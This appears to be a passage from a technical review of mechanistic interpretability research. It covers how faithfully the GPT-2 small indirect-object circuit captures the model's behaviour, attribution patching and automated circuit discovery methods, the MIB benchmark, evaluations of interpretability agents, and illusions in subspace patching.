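The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues count a sentence as correct if "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", even if another word is more probable than "Mary". Moghadasi and Ghaderi have the model generate three tokens, choosing the most probable one each time, and count the sentence as correct only if the first word is "Mary". Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%. Wang and colleagues would count this as correct, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi would not. Such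 cases are plausible because the correct name has an average probability of only 49%.

The choice of sentences also matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 prompts with eight objects, and 42 of the 61 failures came from the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys". The failure rate was 93.3% for these prompts and 7.5% for the others. They repeated the test with five random sets of prompts. Accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%, and prompts with "the keys" failed at least 75% of the time in each set.

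They first suspected that a feature associated with cryptographic keys was interfering with the choice of name. But when they removed it from the state before layer 8, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simpler possibility is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the manager". The scoring can't distinguish this from a preference for the wrong name.

The circuit is an account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and the 99.3% figure measures that choice. A test based on the logit difference would not detect any effect of "the keys" that leaves the difference between the two names' logits unchanged, even if that effect changed what the model writes.

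### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

GPT-2 small succeeds on 99% of sentences, so almost any procedure that solves the task will agree with it almost all the time. The rule "output the name that occurs only once" would agree with the model on every sentence the model gets right, so we can tell the two apart only on the sentences it gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the two kinds of sentence. GPT-2 small ranked the subject above the indirect object in 884 of 100,000 sentences. They ran the 26-head circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others.

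| Replacement for missing heads | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| One other sentence | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Trained constants | about 100% | 10.0% |

With averages, the circuit picks the right name in 85% of the cases where the model picks the wrong one, so here it is closer to the ideal rule than to GPT-2 small. But in 100,000 sentences, we would expect it to make about 630 mistakes, about 500 of them on sentences the model gets right.

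Resampling raises the agreement on mistakes to 40.6%, but mostly by making the circuit less accurate. The circuit then fails on nearly 9% of the sentences that the model gets right, which would be about 8,700 additional mistakes. Circuits that automatic methods found for the same task also missed most of the model's mistakes when averages replaced the missing parts. They reproduced between 11.8% and 41.7% of those mistakes, except for the circuit in the second row of the earlier table, which reproduced 11.4%.

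Small margins don't fully explain why the indirect-object circuits agree less with the model on its mistakes than on its correct answers. If "John" beats "Mary" by only 0.1 logits, a small inaccuracy anywhere could reverse the order, so failing to reproduce that mistake would tell us little about the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that the model had given by similarly small margins. The difference in agreement shrank considerably in some of their other tasks, but it remained for all the indirect-object circuits they tested.

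Zhang and colleagues' larger circuit, which reproduces 75% of the mistakes, provides further evidence. It adds 63 combinations of a head and a position, and its agreement on sentences that the model gets right falls only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Two controls make it unlikely that these additions just make the circuit err more often:

- Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes.
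- Raising the subject's logit by a constant, enough to cause the same loss on correct sentences, reproduced only 20%.

The larger circuit also did better under resampling, although Zhang and colleagues had chosen its heads using averages. Agreement rose from 41% to 61% on mistakes and from 91% to 98% on correct sentences. The added heads therefore seem to do something that the original circuit doesn't, even on ordinary sentences, at least when the other heads supply unrelated information.

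How serious the omission is depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. An account of how the model does the task can reasonably leave out influences that sometimes interfere, such as the object in the sentence, but an account of why the model chooses a particular name has to include them. Zhang and colleagues take the second view and hold that a good explanation must reproduce the model's mistakes, although doing so is not sufficient. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also supports this view, since it requires the circuit to include every component that the model uses.

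### Why three heads can be enough

Far fewer than 26 heads suffice under a different test. He and colleagues start with two sentences that differ only in the repeated name, such as the usual one about Mary and John and a version in which Mary gives the drink. They run the model on the first sentence, the base, but replace the outputs of a set of heads $S$ at the final token with those heads' outputs on the second sentence, the donor. Everything else runs normally. The intervention succeeds if the model now prefers the donor's answer, "John".

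The score $\mu_S$ is the share of sentence pairs for which this works. The size of the smallest set that beats a threshold $\tau$ is

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

The researchers picked the 14 most influential heads in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 sentence pairs. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them. At $\tau = 0.9$, no single head or pair is enough in GPT-2 small, but one set of three is. In each of the five retrained models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough.

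This doesn't contradict the 26-head circuit. Nine of the 26 heads detect the repeated name and act before the final token, so He and colleagues' sets could not include them. In the patched run these heads still detect the repeated name in the base sentence, but the copied outputs override the result. The other heads also keep running, whereas Wang and colleagues ablate every head outside their circuit. Wang and colleagues had already shown that copying the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads from a sentence of this kind reverses the model's preference on average. He and colleagues have in effect found a bottleneck for the choice of name.

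The random seed alone may not explain why GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and a Stanford project trained the others with its own recipe. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other is cleaner. They all need two heads at the 0.9 threshold, but at 0.95 some need two and others three.

A count like this can change when the scores hardly do. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, the two models fall on opposite sides of the 95% threshold. In one of the retrained models, the number of heads needed to reach that threshold rose from two to three late in training and then fell back to two, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. The count is therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the locations of the heads, which also vary from model to model.

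Choosing a set after trying many also makes false claims likely, because among hundreds of candidates some will score well by luck. He and colleagues scored every candidate on the same prompts and accepted the claim if any of them beat the threshold. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, they accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. They avoid this with a sequential test that draws new sentence pairs until the evidence is strong enough, which limits the chance of a false claim to 5%.

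They applied this test to seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and also to a simple form of factual recall, naming a country's capital. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 0.9 threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models need exactly three. So differences between equally accurate models aren't limited to GPT-2 or to indirect objects, although the warning about thresholds applies here too.

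### Reordered, passive and three-person sentences

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences from the same 15 templates that they had used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit found on one form of a task works on another. They did not use the 26 heads. They ran an automatic search on each form separately and kept the top 5% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections, or about 1,600. Their sentence forms included:

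- the usual sentence with either the indirect object or the subject named first
- a passive, "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by"
- three people, two of whom (John and Mary) give a drink to the third (Sam)
- a sentence that repeats both names, because Mary is talking on the phone before John gives her the drink
- letters for names, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person".

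A circuit fails to transfer if it scores worse on the new form than the circuit found on that form, by more than chance variation in the test sentences would produce. For GPT-2 small, that variation is between 3 and 10 percentage points. The table gives the normalised faithfulness for the seven comparisons.

| Forms A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | A's circuit on A |
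|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object first, subject first | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Indirect object first, passive | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Subject first, passive | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Two people, three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Two people, both names repeated | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Three people, both names repeated | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Names, letters | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

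In GPT-2 small, no pair of circuits works in both directions. Six pairs work in only one direction, and the pair for names and letters fails in both. That pair also fails in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Rai and colleagues take failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different forms of the same task.

The evidence for different mechanisms in the other six pairs is weaker than the count suggests. The circuit found on subject-first sentences scores 0.85 on passives, while the circuit found on passives scores only 0.52. On each of the seven sets of sentences that Rai and colleagues used, the subject-first circuit is never more than 0.06 below the circuit found on that set, and it is often well above it. It seems more likely that the search finds poor circuits for some sentence forms than that the model switches mechanisms.

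The overlap between circuits supports this reading. Rai and colleagues measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. In GPT-2 small, circuits for different word orders and numbers of people overlap by 0.54 to 0.57 on average. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same data overlap by only 0.58, so the differences between forms are hardly larger than the noise in the search. The circuits for names and letters are a real exception, with an overlap of 0.30.

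GPT-2 small also does poorly on some of these forms. Its accuracy is 60.8% with three people and 68.4% when both names are repeated, compared with about 99% for the usual sentences. A low score for the circuit on these forms may therefore partly reflect the model's own difficulty with them.

But some of the asymmetry is probably real. When Rai and colleagues patched each connection directly instead of using the faster approximation, each circuit scored much better on the type of sentence it was found on. The circuit found on sentences that name the indirect object first still scored only 0.54 on subject-first sentences. The circuit found on subject-first sentences scored 0.94 on those sentences and transferred to the other type with a score of 0.93.

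None of this tests the 26-head circuit itself. Nainani and colleagues come closest. They searched for a circuit on sentences that repeat both names, and found the same 26 heads with some additional connections. Rai and colleagues compare connections, so their results are compatible with the same heads exchanging information somewhat differently in each form.

They also show that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed indirect-object sentences with a second task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of names. The circuit found on the second task alone scored −0.47 on indirect objects, which is worse than an empty circuit. The circuit found on indirect objects scored 0.24 on sequences. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both, and its faithfulness score didn't reveal that it combined two different computations. The usual indirect-object sentences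 also mix two orders of names, so a good average score can't show that GPT-2 small handles both in the same way.

### Sufficient heads, the mechanism, or the only mechanism?

The claim that the 26 heads suffice holds within limits. They recover most of GPT-2 small's preference for the indirect object on the original templates when every MLP is left running and the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages. The score drops to 0.644 when the other heads process a different sentence, so even this claim depends on how those heads are treated. The result is also not unique to the full set, since 13 of the 26 heads do at least as well on the same measure.

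It is more accurate to call these heads a large part of the mechanism than *the* mechanism. Faithfulness doesn't establish the stronger claim. The best support for it is that Wang and colleagues predicted what individual classes of heads do, and changing the signals between them had roughly the expected effects on the answer. This is good evidence that the circuit contains the main steps GPT-2 small uses to handle typical sentences. But the greedy sets and the missing mistakes both show that heads outside the circuit also influence the choice.

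The tests don't show that this circuit is the only mechanism. He et al. point out that we can show a set of heads is sufficient by finding one that works, but to show that no other set would work, we have to rule out every alternative. Even ruling out every pair of heads in one model took them between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, and there are far too many sets of 26 heads to test this way. We also know of alternatives in GPT-2 small, where backup heads keep the answer almost intact when the Name Movers are removed.

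## Can the search for components be made cheaper or automatic?

A patching experiment needs one extra run of the model for every component, token position and pair of prompts. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is 15 tokens long, including the start-of-text marker that researchers often add. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs, plus the two that supply the clean and corrupted activations. Averaging over 200 pairs of prompts brings the total to more than 432,000 runs.

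Some of these runs are unnecessary because, if the two sentences differ only in the second "John", the heads compute the same outputs in both runs before that word. Skipping those positions leaves five, or 720 runs per pair. But the number of runs grows quickly for smaller units and larger models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has about 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, if each neuron counts once per position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

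### One estimate for every component

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Let $M$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let $a$ be one component's activation. Near the corrupted value of $a$, the metric is approximately linear:

$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx M(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

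The last term is the estimated effect of restoring the clean activation. The gradient $\partial M/\partial a$ measures how fast the metric changes with each entry of the activation. If an activation has two entries that differ by 0.5 and −1 between the runs, and the gradient is (2, 0.4), the estimate is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6 logits.

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component at every position. Each pair of prompts therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. To estimate the effect of noising instead, researchers take the gradient in the clean run and reverse the sign of the activation difference.

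The same idea works for connections between components. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the effect of patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ is approximately the change in $u$'s output multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses this estimate to discard the least important connections, a method called *edge attribution patching*. The method recovered published circuits better, averaged over several tasks, than the existing automatic methods, including the slower search described below.

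### When the slope is misleading

The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation, but it can be very wrong if the curve is flat at one end. Attention weights often behave this way. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and one other position. If $s$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for the other position, the weight on "Mary" is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

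Suppose also that the head adds $4w$ to the logit difference. In the clean run $s = 6$, so $w = 0.998$. In the corrupted run $s = -2$, so $w = 0.119$. Copying the corrupted score into the clean run changes the logit difference by 4 × (0.119 − 0.998), or about −3.51.

The slope of $4w$ is $4w(1 - w)$, which is only about 0.01 at $s = 6$. Multiplying it by the change in $s$, −8, gives an estimate of −0.08. A search based on this estimate would discard a head that matters a lot. The table compares ways of estimating the effect in this example.

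| Method | Estimated change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Actual patching | −3.51 |
| Slope in the clean run | −0.08 |
| Slope in the corrupted run | −3.36 |
| Average slope at five points | −3.11 |
| Recomputed attention weight | −3.51 |

The slope in the corrupted run works well here, but it would fail too if the corrupted score were −6, because the curve is also flat there.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over several points between the two runs, a technique known as integrated gradients. In the example, the five points are −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6, and some of them fall on the steep part of the curve. In a real model, their method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five different proportions and computes the gradients for each blend. The estimate for a connection becomes

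$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} g_v^{(k)},$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of component $u$, and $g_v^{(k)}$ is the gradient at the input of $v$ for the $k$-th blend. Every connection shares the same five blends, so the cost stays low. But blending the prompts does not move each internal activation along a straight line, so the result remains an approximation however many blends there are.

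Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the clean output as the metric. In the clean run this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the ordinary estimate would be zero for every connection.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and found that averaged gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as those from single gradients, and sometimes far more so. On a subject-verb agreement task, the single-gradient method gave too little weight to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. The averaged estimates were better at identifying the few most important connections, though they were not consistently closer to the true patching effects.

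Neither method did well on the indirect-object task when the metric was the logit difference. Their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

Kramár and colleagues correct two errors instead. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weight exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. The last row of the table shows this correction, which is exact there because the logit difference is linear in the weight. For a whole model, the correction takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

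The second error occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 2 logits, but later layers subtract 1.9 in response, so its true effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates that response by 5%, the estimate is 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, a twentieth of the true effect. Name Movers could be vulnerable to this error because head 10.7 opposes what they write.

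To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the estimates. If a single layer of a 12-layer model produces the whole response, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.005. They divide the sum by 11 rather than 12 because the head's own layer contributes nothing, which gives (2 + 10 × 0.005)/11 ≈ 0.19. This is nearly twice the true effect, but it is large enough for the search to find the head.

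An overestimate does little harm because Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide what to patch first. They then actually patch the highest-ranked components, which removes false positives. To check whether they missed any, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which partly accounts for how the slope changes. Such a correction can't fix every case. In the attention example, adding the second-order term of the Taylor series improves the clean-run estimate only from −0.08 to −0.39.

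### Removing connections one by one

Attribution patching speeds up the measurement of each component. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the series of decisions that Wang and colleagues had made by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes connections.

1. Start at the output and work backwards through the components.
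2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output distribution is from the full model's, using KL divergence. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every other incoming connection, then move on to the next component.

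The remaining connections form the circuit. Researchers still have to choose the task, the prompts and the threshold, and work out what the components do.

Each decision ACDC makes depends on what it has already removed, which matters when components back each other up. If A and B form an OR, removing either one from the intact model changes nothing, so separate tests would discard both. After ACDC removes A, B becomes necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but omits A, and testing in the opposite order would have omitted B. Small losses can also accumulate, because the threshold applies to each removal separately. With $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC would accept twenty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.05, though together they raise it by 1.

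Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with this threshold on 50 indirect-object sentences from a single template, which took eight minutes on one graphics processor. The circuit contained nine heads, all of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It included Name Movers and S-Inhibition heads but not the Negative Name Movers. With a threshold of about 0.004, the search also found the Negative Name Movers, but it kept several heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

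To judge the method across many thresholds, they calculated a score called the area under the curve. It is roughly the probability that a connection from the published circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The score depended heavily on the setup:

| Replacement for removed connections | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Value on a corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.589 |
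| Zero | 0.539 | 0.447 |

Only the first combination recovers the published circuit well. The logit difference works poorly here partly because the algorithm is set up to keep it high, so removing a head that opposes the right answer counts as an improvement. ACDC never found the Negative Name Movers, which are heads of this kind, with this metric. Researchers who don't already know the circuit couldn't compute such scores to decide which setup to trust.

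### Is the published circuit the right answer?

These scores treat the hand-found circuit as correct. Wang and colleagues described that circuit as a set of heads, but the comparison needs a list of connections. Conmy and colleagues made the list by linking every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, then adding all connections between these heads and the MLPs, inputs and outputs. Many of its 1,041 connections involve MLPs that Wang and colleagues never searched. Conmy and colleagues warn that the list probably includes some irrelevant connections and misses more important ones.

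An automatic method therefore scores lower when it finds a component that the published circuit wrongly omits. Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small's mistakes shows that heads outside the 26 affect the answer, so heads 9.2 and 11.11 are not necessarily errors. A method can also match most of the published circuit but miss a connection that everything else depends on. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness directly, which doesn't require a published circuit.

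Rai and colleagues question whether there is a single correct circuit to find. Most automatic methods average a connection's score over all the prompts, which assumes that the model handles every prompt the same way. Because circuits found on one form of the indirect-object task often did not transfer to another, they group prompts with similar attribution scores before the search, then find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, since similar scores don't prove that the model uses the same mechanism.

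### A benchmark for search methods

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, compares methods by the faithfulness of their circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the connections, the main score is

$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

A perfect method scores 0. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task, which provides a real ground truth, unlike the published circuit for GPT-2 small. The last column gives the area under the curve for this small model, where higher is better. Lower is better in the other columns.

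| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Actual patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Same, averaged over blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Same, averaged over blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
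| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Averaging gradients helps most in Qwen-2.5 and doesn't change the score in GPT-2 small or Llama-3.1. Blending activations gives slightly better results than blending prompts on this task, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Across all the benchmark's tasks, Hanna and colleagues' method of blending prompts does best on average. Methods that select whole components do much worse, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

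Actual patching performs best only in GPT-2 small, although it measures exactly what the other methods estimate. It was too slow to run on the two largest models, and the researchers used fewer prompts for it elsewhere, which may explain some of its failures. Both actual patching and attribution patching assess each connection separately, so their results can be wrong about what happens when many are missing at once.

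The score of 0.03 in GPT-2 small seems to conflict with Hanna and colleagues' finding that gradient-based circuits levelled off at 0.6. But the benchmark's score mostly reflects large circuits. Suppose a method reaches a faithfulness of only 0.6 with up to 5% of the connections, but reaches 1 with 10% or more. Its score is

$$0.4 \times 0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.03.$$

Hanna and colleagues looked at circuits with at most about 6% of the connections, so both results could be right. The benchmark's score is therefore a weak guide for researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand.

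### Learning the whole circuit at once

Some methods avoid testing connections separately by training a weight for each one. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix each head's output $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\epsilon_i.$$

Training adjusts all the weights $\lambda_i$ together to keep the model's output close to normal while letting through as little information as possible. Heads that still have high weights after training form the circuit. A version for connections works the same way.

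On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this method recovered the published heads better than ACDC and attribution patching did. On the task of completing a year with a larger number, it did worse than ACDC, perhaps because that task has many right answers. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million connections, it did about as well as edge attribution patching.

The search doesn't need corrupted prompts, which Bian and colleagues present as an advantage. However, the noise has the same mean and variance as the head's outputs on the task's prompts. Its mean can therefore preserve information that all the prompts share, but the information that varies between them is lost. The choice of prompts still determines what the search can detect, though less visibly than when each prompt is paired with a corrupted version.

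### Can a language model do the research?

Automatic searches find components but don't explain what they do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 Anthropic model, for this second step. The agent is given the heads and MLPs of a known circuit instead of having to find them. For each one, it proposes hypotheses, runs patching experiments, inspects attention patterns and revises its explanation. A second model, GPT-5, then judges whether the explanation matches the published one.

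The agent did fairly well on six circuits from earlier papers, including the indirect-object circuit. But when the researchers asked Claude about that circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. It correctly named all four S-Inhibition heads and all three Name Movers, but wrongly listed 1.4 and 2.2 as Duplicate Token heads. An agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may therefore only be remembering it. This would be easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude did not mention that it recognised the task and mostly used different terms from the original paper.

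Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. If the agent relied only on memory, this should hardly affect its explanations. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory can't fully explain the agent's performance. Below that level accuracy changed little, either because the pattern was still detectable in the data or because the agent was filling the gaps from memory.

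A model that received a fixed set of results and explained them in one attempt did about as well as the agent, so the score didn't measure how well the agent designed experiments. The agent also wasn't always wrong when it disagreed with a published explanation. An earlier study had classed head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a Previous Token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

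Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They use this to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the indirect-object circuit, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, which is better than random groups (−0.28) but clearly worse than the published classes (0.21), which the agent could reproduce from memory.

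ACDC and attribution patching don't draw on published papers, but researchers can still tune them to give familiar results. For example, Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because it recovers several known circuits. To reduce this risk, *MIB* includes two question-answering tasks that had received little or no circuit research and keeps some of its test data private.

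## Can patching a single direction point to the wrong place?

The residual stream at END after layer 8 of GPT-2 small contains the position signal that steers the Name Movers, along with the repeated name and presumably much else. Patching the whole state copies all of this, so a researcher who wants to find out how the model represents the position signal has to patch only part of the state.

Copying single neurons rarely solves this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and the model often spreads one piece of information over many neurons. Many researchers therefore assume that a model represents a feature as a *direction*, a weighted combination of an activation's entries. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the same component's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

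$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v.$$

The projection $v \cdot a$ measures how far an activation $a$ extends along $v$. The patch replaces the projection of B's activation with that of A's and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

### Searching for a direction

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses a variable, such as which name comes first, and works out how the output should change when it changes. Gradient descent then adjusts $v$ until patching along it produces those outputs, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where" strategy. Researchers usually score the result by *interchange accuracy*, the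 share of prompt pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted output. The method works with several directions at once, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns how many to use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to look for the position signal. They trained the patch to make the model favour the indirect object when two sentences had the names in the same order, and the subject when the order differed. This training rewards any direction that changes the output as intended, even if the unpatched model doesn't use it.

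### How an unused direction can change the output

Suppose a component's activation has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the component adds $3h_2$ to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first entry differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, so Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *causally disconnected*. The second is *dormant*, meaning that changing it would affect later layers, but it is 0 on both prompts. The component therefore adds nothing to the logit difference on either prompt.

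Now patch from A into B along the diagonal $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$. The projections are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = (0, 1).$$

The component now adds 3 logits. The difference in $h_1$ has pushed $h_2$ to a value that it takes on neither prompt.

| Patched from A into B | Patched activation | Logits added |
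|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $h_1$ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $h_2$ only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Other diagonal $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −3 |

The same algebra is consistent with two interpretations. The component may play no part in the task, and the patch created a pathway through it, or the component may contain two directions that both carry the variable, with opposite effects that normally cancel.

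### The position signal in an MLP

To test whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues chose the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. It lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Its 3,072 neurons feed a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations cannot affect anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's *nullspace*, and the remaining ones form its *row space*.

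They trained one direction in these neurons' activations at END and another in the residual stream after the layer, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
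| MLP, row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, part of that direction the Name Movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the indirect object, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the effect disappears when the direction's nullspace part is removed. That part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part does. This roughly matches the two-dimensional example. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned.

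The evidence for the residual-stream direction is much stronger. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads also write to it.

Makelov and colleagues recommend these checks for any learned direction: patch the whole component, patch only the part that later layers can read, and compare how strongly each part varies with the input. They also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every update to a token position passes through it, and identifying which components write to the direction and read from it.

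### Factual recall and weight edits

They repeated the experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Patching along such a direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they kept only the row-space part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

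These patches closely resemble ROME, which edits a fact by adding a *rank-one* matrix $ab^\top$ to an MLP's second matrix $W$. For an activation $x$, the two interventions add the following to the MLP's output:

$$\text{edit: } (b \cdot x)\,a, \qquad \text{patch from } x': \ (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv.$$

A one-dimensional activation patch and a rank-one edit such as ROME both measure the activation along one direction and write the result along another. To make the patch match the edit, Makelov and colleagues let the patching direction $v$ have any length and set the source activation $x'$ to zero. This modified patch closely approximated ROME in layers 20 to 35, but had almost no effect without its nullspace component. A successful edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in an MLP that never stored the fact.

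### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a direction isn't suspect just because part of it lies in the nullspace. Earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and this variation can include directions that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore have a nullspace part, and removing that part can weaken the patch. They regard directions like the one in the MLP as ordinary distributed representations, which are facts about the network that a good method should find.

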